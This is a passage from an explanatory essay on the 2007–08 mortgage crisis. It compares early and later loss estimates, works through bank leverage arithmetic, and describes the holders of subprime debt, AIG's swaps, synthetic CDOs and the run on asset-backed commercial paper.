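| September 2008 | Hatzius, first version | Credit losses, all home mortgages | Flat, down 10%, down 20% | $473, $636 and $868 billion |

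### Credit losses and market losses

On 31 August 2007, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, Bernanke pointed out that investors' losses around the world had already far exceeded even the most pessimistic forecasts of credit losses on subprime loans. Dudley later called this the major conundrum of the episode. Explaining it requires first distinguishing investors' losses from credit losses on the loans themselves.

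Suppose a bond will eventually repay 95 cents on the dollar, a credit loss of 5 cents. If frightened buyers will pay only 70 cents for it today, an owner who must sell, or who must record the bond at its market price, loses 30 cents now. The other 25 cents may be recovered over several years, but only by whoever owns the bond then. A firm with debts due next week therefore cannot judge how much trouble it is in from a forecast of credit losses, even a perfect one.

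The price that people watched most closely was the ABX, a family of indexes launched in January 2006. Each index tracked the cost of insuring securities from 20 representative subprime deals of the previous six months, with a separate price for each rating. The insurance was a credit default swap, a contract in which one party pays a fee and the other covers losses on a bond. The quoted price falls as the insurance gets more expensive, and the simplest reading is that a price of 86 means an expected loss of 14 percent. These are the prices that Blundell-Wignall gives for securities issued in the second half of 2006:

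| Original rating | 7 September 2007 | 30 November 2007 | 14 March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 95 | 77 | 56 |
| AA | 77 | 47 | 22 |
| A | 50 | 28 | 11 |
| BBB | 36 | 20 | 9 |

He converted such prices into a dollar figure by averaging them across the ratings and years of issue, weighting each by its share of the market, and applying the result to all mortgage securities without a guarantee from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government. In September 2007 the average price was 87.7, so the implied loss was 12.3 percent of $2,378 billion, or $292 billion. By 14 March 2008 the average had fallen to 60.2, and the implied loss was 39.8 percent of $2,228 billion, or $887 billion.

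Blundell-Wignall did not believe the second number, although six months earlier he had based his own estimate on the first. Trading had become so thin that central banks were at times the only ones making a market in these securities, and he thought the prices reflected panic and a shortage of buyers more than they reflected expected defaults. He therefore built a forecast without them, modeling the subprime delinquency rate from economic growth, unemployment and house prices, and assuming that lenders would recover 40 to 50 percent of each defaulted loan. The model estimated losses of $352 billion to $422 billion. Even if lenders recovered nothing, it estimated $703 billion, well below what the prices implied.

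His case against the prices is partly right. During a panic, a seller of insurance wants to be paid for the risk and for the difficulty of getting out of the contract, and both push these prices below any unbiased forecast of repayment. Hatzius adds that "the cat would be chasing its own tail" if analysts took their forecasts from prices and traders took their prices from forecasts.

But the forecast had weaknesses too. It assumed a recession about as mild as the one in 2001, with unemployment peaking at 6.1 percent, and a fall in the OFHEO house price index of at most about 2 percent in a year. Within months, OFHEO's measure of purchase prices was falling more than twice as fast.

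Much of the gap also arose because the ABX covers only subprime, the worst part of the market, while Blundell-Wignall applied it to a pool of securities of which more than 40 percent were not subprime. A loss of 39.8 percent on the $1.3 trillion of subprime loans alone is about $520 billion, near the top of Hatzius's range of subprime projections, which runs from about $305 billion to $525 billion depending on house prices. In November 2008 Goldman Sachs's own model, which uses ABX prices in a more detailed way, gave an implied subprime loss of $388.5 billion. This was close to Hatzius's central forecast of $402 billion, largely because forecasts had risen.

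### What investors finally lost

Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee through the end of 2013. By then, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3 percent on average, and the subprime ones among them had lost less. These losses were far smaller than the AAA index had suggested when it stood at 56, though the index covered some of the worst loans. Some securities lost more than the average, but most owners of AAA subprime securities who were able to wait got nearly all their money back.

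AAA slices of subprime pools did better than those of Alt-A or prime pools, probably because the slices beneath them were thicker. Cordell and colleagues report that the average AAA subprime slice could withstand pool losses of 23 percent, compared with 6 percent for AAA slices of prime and Alt-A pools. The rating agencies had asked for this cushion because they expected a fair number of subprime borrowers to default.

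Pool losses of about 8 percent were enough to wipe out the average BBB-rated subprime slice. The consensus forecast was for losses of 3 to 5 percent, which left little room for error, and the March 2008 prices of 9 cents on the dollar for BBB slices were not much too low.

The CDOs had bought those slices. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs built largely from mortgage and similar securities and issued between 1999 and 2007, with a total face value of $641 billion. They estimate that investors will have to write off $420 billion of it, or 65 percent. Holders of the most senior AAA slices lost 55 percent on average, and holders of the junior AAA slices lost 80 percent. Slices at every rating below AAA lost more than 90 percent on average. CDOs issued in 2007 lost 84 percent of their value, while those issued from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20 and 29 percent.

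By March 2011, 71 percent of the $420 billion had already been lost. The rest is an estimate based partly on market prices, so the final total may differ somewhat, but no reasonable adjustment would justify the AAA ratings. An AAA slice of a CDO made from BBB mortgage slices typically had about 25 percent of the deal beneath it to absorb losses first, about the same protection as an AAA slice of an ordinary subprime pool. But the CDO's assets were slices that would all fail together if losses in the mortgage pools were a few percentage points above forecast.

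Adding the $420 billion to the losses on mortgage securities would count some money twice, because a CDO loses money when the mortgage slices it owns do. Some of the $420 billion also came from credit default swaps, in which a CDO sold insurance on mortgage securities it did not own. These swaps made up about $201 billion of the CDOs' assets, and they let CDOs take on $140 billion of exposure to BBB subprime slices with an original value of only $64 billion. When such a slice failed, the CDO's investors paid whoever had bought the insurance. The payment did not make the economy as a whole poorer, but it was a loss to those investors that no forecast of losses on the loans would have included.

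### How wrong the 2007 figures were

Bernanke's range and Dudley's both covered credit losses on subprime loans, so they should be compared with later figures for those losses. Hatzius's central projection, which assumes that house prices fall a further 15 percent from mid-2008, puts subprime losses at $402 billion. That is four times the top of the range Bernanke quoted and eight times the bottom. It is twice the top of Dudley's range and four times the bottom. If Dudley meant only adjustable-rate loans, the matching figure is $291 billion, about one and a half times his upper limit.

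Hatzius's figure is a forecast from the autumn of 2008, and it includes some loans that lenders had not yet made. A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. If all $1.5 trillion of subprime loans had lost 17.1 percent, the rate in Lehman's meltdown scenario, the total would be about $257 billion, and that scenario assumed a smaller fall in house prices than actually occurred. Given the path that prices took, a figure below $200 billion is hard to defend.

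The premise about prime loans was accurate when Bernanke stated it in March 2007, but prime borrowers' good record was a poor guide to what they would do in a slump, because it came from years when almost anyone could refinance or sell. Hatzius estimated that a fall in house prices raises prime foreclosures by about the same percentage as subprime ones. The prime foreclosure rate starts much lower, but there are far more prime loans. In his central projection, losses were $348 billion on mortgages that the industry's data classed as prime, a category that included most Alt-A loans. That was about 4 percent of the roughly $8.5 trillion in mortgages outside subprime, compared with 27 percent for subprime, but it was 46 percent of all the losses he projected.

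The size of the subprime market was a poor guide to total mortgage losses, because the same fall in house prices was damaging the rest of the mortgage market too. The early estimates would have been too low even if prices had fallen less after mid-2008. In the mildest of Hatzius's published scenarios, where prices fall only another 5 percent, losses are about $305 billion on subprime loans and about $245 billion on other mortgages.

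## Who held the losses, and how leverage multiplied them

In the autumn of 2007 William Dudley compared mortgage losses with a bad day on the stock market to show how small the losses were, then spent most of his speech trying to explain why they had done so much harm. Jan Hatzius brought up the same comparison a month later because he thought it was wrong.

### The bad day on the stock market

Dudley compared his estimate of $100 billion to $200 billion in losses with the $16 trillion value of American shares and the $58 trillion net worth of American households. Share prices often move by 1 percent in a day, a change in value of similar size to the losses, and nobody expects a recession to follow. He concluded that the losses had mattered mainly because they put unexpected pressure on banks' balance sheets, the lists of what banks own and owe.

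In mid-November, Hatzius told Goldman Sachs's clients that the analogy between mortgage losses and stock market losses "is wrong", according to Foley (2007), in *US faces $2 trillion credit crunch, warns Goldmans*. He used a larger loss, about $400 billion on all American mortgages, which was still only 2.5 percent of the value of American shares. Households, pension funds and mutual funds own most shares and mostly buy them without borrowing, so when prices fall, they are poorer but usually do nothing. Banks, brokers and hedge funds own a large proportion of mortgages, and they respond to losses by lending less.

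A blog post that reprints part of Hatzius's note, *Goldman Sachs Research Report on Mortgage Defaults* (2007), gives his figures for share ownership. Banks, savings institutions, brokers and government-sponsored enterprises such as Fannie Mae owned less than 3 percent of shares. He thought the total was well below 10 percent even with hedge funds included. A $400 billion loss on shares would therefore cost these institutions at most $12 billion, or $40 billion with hedge funds included. Hatzius expected leveraged investors to lose at least $200 billion from a loss of the same size on mortgages.

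He then multiplied the losses by the banks' leverage. According to the reasoning reported in Wong's *$2 trillion lending crunch seen*, a bank that wants its equity to equal 10 percent of its assets must shrink its assets by $10 for every $1 it loses. A loss of $200 billion would therefore cut lending by $2 trillion. Applying the same multiplication to the stock-market loss gives at most $400 billion, even on the wider count.

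A $2 trillion cut in lending was equal to about 7 percent of all debt, according to the Barron's summary reprinted in *The Big Threat of Mortgage Credit Losses* (2007). Hatzius thought a cut that large could cause a substantial recession if it came within a year, or a long period of weak growth if it took two to four years. He said it might be softened if regulators pressed strong banks to keep lending, or if foreign investors put in new equity, as a Chinese securities firm had just agreed to do at Bear Stearns.

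A US Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes an intensive effort by Goldman Sachs, from December 2006 through 2007, to profit from the collapse of the subprime market. That financial interest is a reason to check the assumptions in Goldman's note, which anyone could do because most of the note was arithmetic.

### How a loss of 2 removes 38

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 5, so it owes 95 and its leverage is 20. It then loses 2 on mortgage securities. It still owes 95, so the whole loss comes out of equity, leaving assets of 98 and equity of 3. Leverage has jumped to almost 33. At a leverage of 20, the bank can hold only 60 of assets, so to get back there it has to get rid of 38 and use the money to repay debt.

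New equity greatly reduces the amount of assets the bank has to sell. If the bank raises 1 by issuing shares, it has assets of 99 and equity of 4, which can support assets of 80 at a leverage of 20, so it now has to sell 19 of assets. An investor who owns the same 100 of assets and has no debt has 98 after the loss and doesn't have to sell anything.

| | Bank, no new equity | Bank, raises 1 of equity | Investor without debt |
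|---|---|---|---|
| Assets and equity before the loss | 100 and 5 | 100 and 5 | 100 and 100 |
| Assets and equity after losing 2 | 98 and 3 | 99 and 4 | 98 and 98 |
| Leverage after the loss | 32.7 | 24.8 | 1 |
| Assets the equity supports at the old leverage | 60 | 80 | 98 |
| Assets to shed | 38 | 19 | none |

It does not take a disaster for a bank to lose 2 percent of its total assets. In October 2007 Dudley listed AAA mortgage securities selling at 85 or 90 cents on the dollar among the things he had never expected to see. A bank with a fifth of its assets in such securities loses 2 percent of the total when their price falls from 100 to 90 cents on the dollar.

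The bank can shed the 38 in two ways. If it sells a bond, the original borrower keeps the money, so the sale mostly hurts the bond's price. If a loan is repaid and the bank doesn't make a new one, some household or business has to borrow elsewhere or do without.

The sales can also cause further losses and more selling. If they push down the price of the bank's remaining 60 of assets by 1 percent, the bank loses another 0.6. That leaves equity of 2.4, which supports only 48 of assets, so the bank has to sell a further 11.4. Other banks that own the same securities also lose money when the price falls, including banks that had no losses before.

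This assumes that the bank wants to return to a leverage of exactly 20, but in practice the target changes. Many banks hold enough equity to cover their value at risk, an estimate of the loss they will exceed only rarely. If that estimate is 5 cents per dollar of assets, a bank with just enough equity to cover it has a leverage of 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If markets become more volatile and the estimate rises to 6 cents, the bank's maximum leverage falls to about 17. So losses usually reduce equity at about the time when each dollar of equity supports fewer assets.

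### From mortgage losses to slower growth

*Leveraged Losses* (Greenlaw, Hatzius, Kashyap and Shin, 2008) used this mechanism to estimate the effect on the whole economy. David Greenlaw worked at Morgan Stanley, Anil Kashyap at the University of Chicago and Hyun Song Shin at Princeton. The four presented the paper in New York on 29 February 2008, with two Federal Reserve policymakers there to criticize it.

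Their first step was the size of the losses, which they estimated in three ways.

They began with a $243 billion loss forecast by Goldman Sachs's bank analysts, which projected defaults from the record of earlier loans. To allow for falling house prices, they raised the assumed defaults on recent subprime loans by a third and let losses on other mortgages reach half their historical peak. These adjustments, which they called "extremely arbitrary," raised the estimate to about $400 billion.

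Another estimate, based on market prices, applied the ABX price for each rating to the amount of subprime securities with that rating. It implied losses of $146 billion on 9 August 2007, $369 billion on 21 November and $371 billion on 21 February 2008. Adding other mortgages brought the last figure above $400 billion. More than half of the $371 billion was on AAA slices, which eventually lost very little, so this method probably overstated the credit losses.

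Finally, they looked at California, Texas and Massachusetts, where house prices had fallen 10 to 15 percent during the 1980s or 1990s. The rate at which mortgages entered foreclosure roughly tripled each time. If the national rate did the same, about $1.5 trillion of extra mortgages would enter foreclosure over several years. If 55 to 60 percent of those ended in repossession and lenders lost half of each repossessed loan, the loss would again be around $400 billion.

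Frederic Mishkin, a Federal Reserve governor, called the agreement "striking" in *On "Leveraged Losses"* (2008). It is somewhat less striking because the first estimate relied so much on judgment. By that autumn, Hatzius's own central projection was $750 billion.

The paper assigned half of the $400 billion in losses, or $200 billion, to leveraged American institutions because two measures put their share of mortgage holdings near half. Federal data showed that they held 51 percent of all home mortgage debt, directly or through securities. A separate company-by-company count of subprime holdings gave 49 percent.

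They then needed the institutions' size and equity. Commercial banks, savings institutions, credit unions, brokers, hedge funds, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together had about $20.5 trillion of assets. The authors assumed leverage of 10, which implies $2.05 trillion of equity. Their formula is the bank example with two adjustments:

new assets = old assets × m × (1 − (1 − k) × L ÷ E)

Here L is the loss, E is equity before the loss, k is the share of the loss that new equity replaces, and m is the new leverage divided by the old. In their main case institutions replace half the loss, so k is 0.5, and cut leverage by 5 percent, so m is 0.95. Total assets then fall by $1.98 trillion. The other cases, in trillions of dollars, run as follows:

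| Share of the loss replaced by new equity | Leverage unchanged | Leverage cut 5% | Leverage cut 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 1.03 | 2.05 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.98 | 2.95 |
| None | 2.00 | 2.93 | 3.85 |

Hatzius's November figure of $2 trillion is in the bottom left, where institutions neither raise equity nor change their leverage. The main case in February comes to almost the same total, but about half of it comes from the 5 percent cut in leverage, which would shrink assets by more than $1 trillion even if the institutions replaced all the money they lost.

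The authors admitted that 5 percent was arbitrary, but they had reason to think it was low, because the average value at risk reported by four large investment banks had doubled between May 2006 and November 2007. Their leverage assumption was also cautious. Adding up the institutions' balance sheets gives equity of $1.68 trillion and leverage of 12.2, which raises the main case to about $2.2 trillion.

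Much of the $1.98 trillion is lending between financial institutions, such as a bank's purchase of Fannie Mae bonds. If a bank sells those bonds back, no household has lost a loan. The authors reasoned that lending to everyone else can come only from the institutions' equity (about 10 percent of their assets) and outside deposits (about 36 percent). They therefore counted 46 percent of the contraction, or $910 billion, as credit that households, businesses and other outside borrowers would lose. In an email quoted by Calculated Risk (2008) in *Leveraged Losses Lessons from the Mortgage Market Meltdown*, Hatzius called this part a "Main Street" event and the rest a "Wall Street" event.

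The last step was to estimate the effect on economic growth. A $910 billion cut in lending takes 3 percentage points off the growth of debt outside the financial sector. In data since 1983, slower debt growth tends to come before slower output growth, but that alone doesn't show causation, since people also borrow less when they expect hard times. To isolate the supply of credit, the estimate used only the changes in debt predicted by two signs of stress among lenders: the gap between banks' borrowing costs and the Treasury bill rate, and a survey of banks' willingness to lend to consumers. On this estimate, each percentage point off debt growth eventually takes 0.44 points off economic growth, so three points take off 1.3, on top of the damage from less homebuilding and lower household wealth.

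Mishkin doubted the 0.44 estimate. When the outlook worsens, lending to banks looks riskier and banks become choosier about borrowers, so both signs can reflect a coming slowdown instead of causing one. He was also surprised that the estimate was about twice the 0.22 from the simple correlation, because removing the effect of borrowers' own caution should have made it smaller. With 0.22, growth falls by only about 0.7 points.

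In July 2007 Bernanke cited subprime losses of $50 billion to $100 billion, which Greenlaw and colleagues estimate implied losses of less than $150 billion on all mortgages. In the same calculation, if leveraged institutions bear half of a $150 billion loss, raise no equity and keep leverage at 10, they shrink by $750 billion, outside borrowers lose about $345 billion of credit, and growth falls by about half a percentage point. That would hardly contradict Bernanke's forecast of moderate growth. If the institutions also cut leverage by 5 percent, the effect on growth more than doubles, to about 1.2 points. By these figures, an official who was right about the losses could still have been badly wrong about the economy, because so much depended on how cautious lenders became.

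### Two kinds of doubt about the estimate

Eric Rosengren, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, thought the paper's loss estimates might be too optimistic. In his remarks, *The Mortgage Meltdown*, he pointed out that the paper considered house price falls of 5, 10 and 15 percent from the end of 2006. Prices had already fallen in all ten large metropolitan areas in the Case-Shiller index, and by more than 10 percent in five of them, while unemployment was still only 4.9 percent. He wanted policymakers to consider the damage if prices and employment fell together, though he did not think this the most likely outcome. He also noted that the paper covered only mortgages. Banks had also turned company buyout loans, credit-card debt and student loans into securities, and investors who no longer trusted the ratings were selling those securities at a discount.

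Rosengren's other objection was that the losses were concentrated. Three large institutions had announced almost $60 billion of write-downs for the last two quarters of 2007, while more than two-thirds of American bank holding companies had increased their capital over the same period. Many small and medium-sized businesses were not complaining about credit, because their banks had bought few subprime securities.

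Concentrating losses in fewer banks does not necessarily change how much banks must shrink in total. Suppose two banks each start with assets of 100 and equity of 5. If each loses 1, each must cut its assets to 80 to keep the same leverage, and their combined assets drop from 200 to 160. If one loses 2 and the other nothing, the first must cut its assets to 60, and the total is again 160. The result changes when one bank's loss exceeds its equity, because it then cannot fully repay its creditors, who suffer losses they hadn't planned for. It also changes if other firms rely on the bank that takes the loss to buy and sell securities. Rosengren reported that some of the large banks were already less willing to do this.

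The three institutions had also raised $36 billion of new equity between October and January. This was about 60 percent of their write-downs, a little more than the half that Greenlaw and colleagues assumed. But capital ratios rose at 354 of the holding companies and fell at 592, since assets had grown faster than capital at many of them.

The estimate could also have been too high. Mishkin argued that banks are "not that special," and that if only banks had been in trouble, other lenders could have replaced some of the credit. He thought the estimate was plausible mainly because the market for new securities had broken down at the same time. Figures from Hatzius partly support him. Between mid-2007 and mid-2008, the market for securities without a government-backed guarantee subtracted 1.3 percentage points from the annual growth of private credit, after adding 2.5 points during the boom.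 Lending backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went from adding 1.0 point to adding 3.1. The two companies replaced some of the lost credit, but their own finances were deteriorating and their leverage was already about 25.

Hatzius repeated the exercise that autumn, using losses of $750 billion and looking more closely at the securities market. He estimated that the cut in credit would lower growth by 2.6 percentage points in both 2008 and 2009.

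### Who owned the subprime debt

The third premise of the containment argument was that many investors shared the losses, most of them outside the insured banks. The company-by-company count that Greenlaw and colleagues adapted from Goldman Sachs allows a fairly direct check.

| Holder | Subprime exposure ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance companies | 319 | 23% |
| US commercial banks | 250 | 18% |
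| US hedge funds | 233 | 17% |
| Foreign banks | 167 | 12% |
| Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and similar | 112 | 8% |
| Finance companies | 95 | 7% |
| US investment banks | 75 | 5% |
| Foreign hedge funds | 58 | 4% |
| Mutual and pension funds | 57 | 4% |

The premise was literally true, since no group held as much as a quarter of the total. American commercial banks held 18 percent, including $95 billion at a subprime lender owned by the British bank HSBC. Without that lender, their share was about 11 percent.

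But this was little comfort, because the risk had spread from one kind of borrower to another. By the same count, banks, hedge funds and government-sponsored enterprises, American and foreign, held about 65 percent. Mutual and pension funds, which could take a loss without having to sell, held 4 percent. In the stock market, the proportions were close to the reverse.

The table is also only a rough guide to losses, because it counts a dollar in the safest slice of a mortgage pool the same as a dollar in the first-loss slice. Mishkin made this criticism of the $200 billion estimate, which is based on the assumption that each institution owned an average mix of slices, when several of the largest banks did not.

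### What the banks kept

Banks kept top CDO slices that paid too little to interest most investors. A bank that wanted to finish a deal and collect its fee might have no choice but to keep them. Their ratings also made this look prudent, but the slices later lost more than half their value on average.

A bank could also end up owning a slice it had sold, if it had promised to buy the asset-backed commercial paper that financed the slice. As long as investors bought the paper, the assets behind it belonged to someone else.

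The bank in the earlier example, with assets of 100 and equity of 5, might also have promised to buy 20 of commercial paper if other buyers left. When they leave, its assets rise to 120 and its equity stays at 5, so its leverage rises from 20 to 24 although it has not lost anything. To return to 20, it has to shed 20 of other assets. If it has also lost 2 on its own securities, it has assets of 118 and equity of 3, and has to shed 58. Without the commercial paper, the same loss would have required it to shed 38.

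Citigroup had made promises of this kind to buyers of paper issued by CDOs, and in 2007 it had to take back about $25 billion of it. When it announced its estimated losses on 4 November, it reported holding about $43 billion of top CDO slices, including that paper. In June, money-market investors had owned more than half of those slices.

Dudley thought that such promises were probably the largest source of pressure on banks that autumn. Greenlaw and colleagues use them to explain why investment banks did not cut their assets and leverage sharply in the third quarter of 2007, as they had in the financial crisis of 1998, even though their own measures of risk were rising. They suggest that banks were "lending against their will," since vehicles and companies were drawing on credit that the banks had promised in calmer times. The banks could not refuse those borrowers, so they cut the lending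 that was optional, mostly loans to each other. This was a conjecture, but it fits the timing, because loans between banks became scarce in August, just as the vehicles began to draw on the promised credit.

Companies were slow to report their losses. On 19 November, Goldman Sachs analysts estimated that the industry would lose $148 billion on CDOs alone, of which companies had so far recognized only about $40 billion (Calculated Risk, 2007, *GS Conference Call*). Lenders therefore had to guess which institutions would announce the other $108 billion.

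### Protection from AIG

Some owners of top CDO slices had bought insurance on them. Much of it came from American International Group (AIG), an insurance company, which sold it as credit default swaps.

According to The New York Times' *The Reckoning* (2008), AIG's high credit rating meant that it did not at first have to post collateral, meaning cash or securities that the other side could keep if AIG failed to pay. But the contracts required it to post collateral as the insured debt fell in value. Suppose AIG has insured a slice with a face value of 100, and the price drops to 80. AIG may have to hand over up to 20 now, even if the slice never misses a payment. If AIG survives until the price recovers, it gets the money back.

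So AIG's need for cash depended on market prices, which fell much faster than homeowners defaulted. AIG was also writing down its own investments. In September 2008, days after letting Lehman Brothers fail, the federal government rescued AIG with $85 billion. People involved told the newspaper that AIG's collapse could have cost Goldman Sachs as much as $20 billion.

AIG was not an insured bank, and in a narrow sense its contracts did move mortgage risk out of the banking system. A bank that had insured its CDO slices could report little exposure to subprime. But when many banks buy protection from one company, they all exchange the risk that American homeowners will default for the risk that the company will be unable to pay. Seven months before AIG's rescue, Mishkin had warned that small losses at key institutions, such as bond and mortgage insurers, could have large and unpredictable effects.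 *Leveraged Losses* left out credit default swaps, so its calculation could not show this danger.

### Copies of the same mortgages

A synthetic CDO mostly sells credit default swaps instead of buying mortgage slices. It passes the fees to its investors, who pay if the slices fail. No lender has to make a new loan, so bankers can copy the same slice as often as they can find people to take each side of the swap.

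In 2006, Goldman Sachs traders held bets on the ABX index that would lose money if subprime securities did badly. They wanted a "structured place to go with the risk," and in September two of the firm's trading desks agreed to create a CDO called Hudson Mezzanine 2007-1. According to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, its purpose was to pass the risk on $1.2 billion of those bets to the CDO's investors. The report also finds that Goldman used mortgage CDOs to help a favored client gain $1 billion.

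Gains and losses on these swaps cancel out across the whole system. Suppose a $10 million mortgage slice fails completely, and four firms have each sold $10 million of protection on it to a different buyer who doesn't own it. The owner loses $10 million, the sellers lose $40 million and the buyers gain $40 million. Together they lose $10 million, the same as they would have without the swaps, so an economist adding up the losses on American mortgages is right to leave the swaps out.

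If each seller has only $6 million of equity, it pays that amount and fails, and each buyer gets $6 million instead of $10 million. The total loss is still $10 million, but four firms have failed because of one slice. A fifth buyer that owned a failed slice and bought protection on it would lose $4 million on a risk it believed it had sold.

The winners' gains may not make up for the losers' cuts in lending. A firm that loses $6 million can support fewer assets, and it has to shrink at once if its lenders insist. A firm that gains $6 million can support more assets, so it could in principle lend to the businesses that the loser has turned away, but nothing obliges it to. A hedge fund that has made $1 billion can pay it out to its investors or leave it in Treasury bills.

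In his May 2007 speech, Bernanke took comfort from investment banks and hedge funds "beginning to fill the void" that CDOs had left as holders of subprime debt. This helped subprime borrowers who needed loans, but it made the financial system less safe because the new holders were more leveraged than commercial banks. By the rough estimates of Greenlaw and colleagues, commercial banks had leverage of about 10, so a fall of about 10 percent in their assets would wipe out their equity. Brokers and hedge funds together had leverage of nearly 32, so a fall of just over 3 percent would be enough. The two Bear Stearns hedge funds ran into trouble in June.

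## How short-term funding spread the damage

The *Leveraged Losses* calculation assumes that banks that lose money choose how far to cut back. A firm that borrows for a few days at a time may not have that choice, because its lenders can ask for their money back first. The last premise of the containment argument, that the system could absorb the losses, assumed that lenders would keep lending in the meantime. In August 2007 many of them stopped, starting with the buyers of asset-backed commercial paper.

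### The run on commercial paper

By mid-2007 special-purpose companies owed almost $1.2 trillion of asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) in the United States, nearly twice as much as in 2004. They used the money to hold car loans, credit-card debt, companies' unpaid bills and mortgage securities. More than half of each day's new paper fell due within four days, and the average maturity of outstanding paper was about 30 days. A company that owned 30-year mortgage debt therefore had to find lenders again every few weeks.

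The main buyers of asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) were money market funds, which promise savers their money back on demand at a dollar a share. The funds earned very little for the risk they took. In the first seven months of 2007, overnight ABCP paid 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than the Federal Reserve's target interest rate. At 0.05 points, a fund with $100 million of ABCP earned about $4,000 a month above the target rate. For a manager with doubts, that was little reason to keep buying and risk having to explain a loss or late payment on $100 million. Finding out what was behind the paper would probably have cost more than the extra $4,000.

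Short-term funding is vulnerable to runs, in which lenders withdraw together because each fears that the others will. On 6 August 2007 the lender American Home Mortgage filed for bankruptcy, and the company that issued its commercial paper used a clause that let it repay investors late. BNP Paribas froze some of its investment funds three days later. Two issuers defaulted on their commercial paper that month, the first defaults in more than six years.

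*The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2009) measured what followed, using records of all 693,762 sales of new ABCP in the US market that year by 349 issuing companies, known as programs. It counts a program as suffering a run in any week when more than 10 percent of its paper falls due and it sells no new paper, and in every later week until it sells some. A program with $1 billion outstanding and $150 million due would not count as being in a run if it sold even $1 million of new paper, so the measure probably understates the trouble.

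Before August, fewer than 5 percent of programs were in a run in any week. The share was above 30 percent by the end of September and about 40 percent, or more than 120 programs, by the end of the year. The amount of paper outstanding fell by $190 billion in August and another $160 billion by December. Few programs recovered. Earlier in the year, a program in a run usually had a 20 to 50 percent chance of selling paper again the next week, but by December the chance was close to zero. Investors who stayed also lent for shorter periods. Paper due in under ten days rose from 66 percent of new issues to 82 percent in August and September, so programs had to find willing buyers more often.

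If investors had known which programs held bad mortgages, they could have left those and stayed with the rest. To measure how selective investors were, Covitz and colleagues estimated each program's chance of a run from its type, sponsor, credit rating and whether it could repay late. Runs were more common than these features could explain from the week of 9 August until the end of September. After that, the features explained the runs fairly well.

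Even in those seven weeks, programs that bought loans and unpaid bills from many companies and had no subprime exposure were less likely than others to suffer a run. Between July and December, their outstanding commercial paper fell by about 10 percent, while that of structured investment vehicles (SIVs) fell by about 80 percent. SIVs borrowed partly through commercial paper to buy highly rated securities, and planned to sell some of them if they ran short of cash.

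Investors pulled their money out of SIVs but mostly stayed with securities arbitrage programs, which banks had set up to hold similar assets. Both had about a quarter of their money in highly rated mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee, and outsiders could not see exactly which ones. But the sponsoring banks had typically promised to cover all of the arbitrage programs' paper, while SIVs had no such promise.

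An investor who left a sound program in August may have been acting rationally. The bank behind it might have had to rescue several other programs at once, and no group of banks could have taken on the whole $1.2 trillion. The data partly support this explanation. In August and September, runs became more common as banks' own borrowing costs rose, but they did not show the expected relationship to the fall in subprime bond prices. However, the study records each program's type and not its actual holdings, so some of the programs that look sound may have held bad assets.

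### From the programs to the banks, and on to other borrowers

A program that cannot sell new paper has to sell assets or call on a bank. In his October 2007 speech, Dudley described the strain on banks as it was happening. Besides funding the programs they had promised to support, banks were stuck with new mortgages that investors no longer wanted in securitized form, and with promised buyout loans that they might not be able to sell. Because nobody knew how much more cash the banks would need, those with money to spare began lending it overnight instead of for one or three months.

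Longer loans between banks became expensive as a result. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, track the gap between the rate on three-month loans between banks and the expected cost of borrowing overnight over the same period. It was about 0.08 percentage points in the first half of 2007, 0.40 on 9 August and 0.96 on 10 September. On a loan of $1 billion, the extra cost over three months rose from $200,000 to $2.4 million. Some banks switched to borrowing overnight, so they too had to find lenders every day. Others turned to the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored system that lends to mortgage lenders, and its loans grew by $110 billion in August.

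The trouble then reached borrowers who had nothing to do with subprime:

- **Prime home buyers.** The rate on a prime jumbo mortgage had been about 0.25 points above the rate on a smaller loan that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy. Dudley reports that the gap widened to about one point, because banks now had to keep the jumbo loans. On a $600,000 mortgage, that adds about $4,500 a year in interest.
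- **Companies with weak credit ratings.** CDOs and similar vehicles had been important buyers of their bonds. When investors stopped buying CDOs of any kind, these companies almost stopped issuing bonds.
- **Sponsors of sound programs.** Some commercial paper that had both real assets and a full bank promise behind it paid more than the same bank's unsecured paper. Investors had come to see the assets as a drawback.

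Unlike the programs, commercial banks could protect themselves by borrowing from the Federal Reserve. They borrowed very little, but they pledged more than $150 billion of additional collateral so that they could borrow if they needed to. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) conclude in *Sizing Up Repo* that a shortage of cash hurt the banks less than the assets of doubtful value that came back onto their balance sheets and used up their capital.

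Dudley thought in October that the situation had improved. Investors had learned to tell one program from another, the ABCP market was no longer shrinking rapidly, and SIVs made up only about 5 percent of it. He was right that investors had become more selective, but the share of programs in a run rose again in November.

### Doubt about where the losses were

Gorton, an economist at Yale, argues in *The Panic of 2007* that the panic came from missing information. In his account, each step from mortgage pools to CDOs to SIVs made it harder for investors to work out what the underlying mortgages were worth. The banks that built these securities understood the design better than the buyers did, but neither group knew where all the risk had gone. When the ABX index collapsed in 2007, lenders learned that there were large losses but had no way to find out who was bearing them.

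On this view, the size of the subprime losses is a poor explanation of the damage. Gorton (2010), in *E-coli, Repo Madness, and the Financial Crisis*, compares about $1.2 trillion of subprime debt with about $20 trillion for the whole banking system, including the part that ran on securities and repo. About 82 percent of the subprime debt had AAA ratings and had so far lost very little. He likens subprime debt to E. coli, a small amount of which can cause big problems. If 2 packets of meat in every 100 are contaminated and shoppers know which ones, they avoid only those 2, but if they don't know, many will stop buying meat for a while and the 98 good packets will go unsold too.

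Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) had little exposure to subprime mortgages on average, yet the sector practically disappeared. *The Subprime Panic* (Gorton 2008) reports the results of Standard & Poor's August 2007 review of their holdings. On average, subprime and home-equity securities were about 2 percent of a SIV's assets, and CDOs built from asset-backed securities were under 0.3 percent, though two SIVs had much more. If half of that 2 percent had been worthless, the typical SIV would have lost 1 percent of its assets, and its junior investors would have taken the loss before the holders of its commercial paper.

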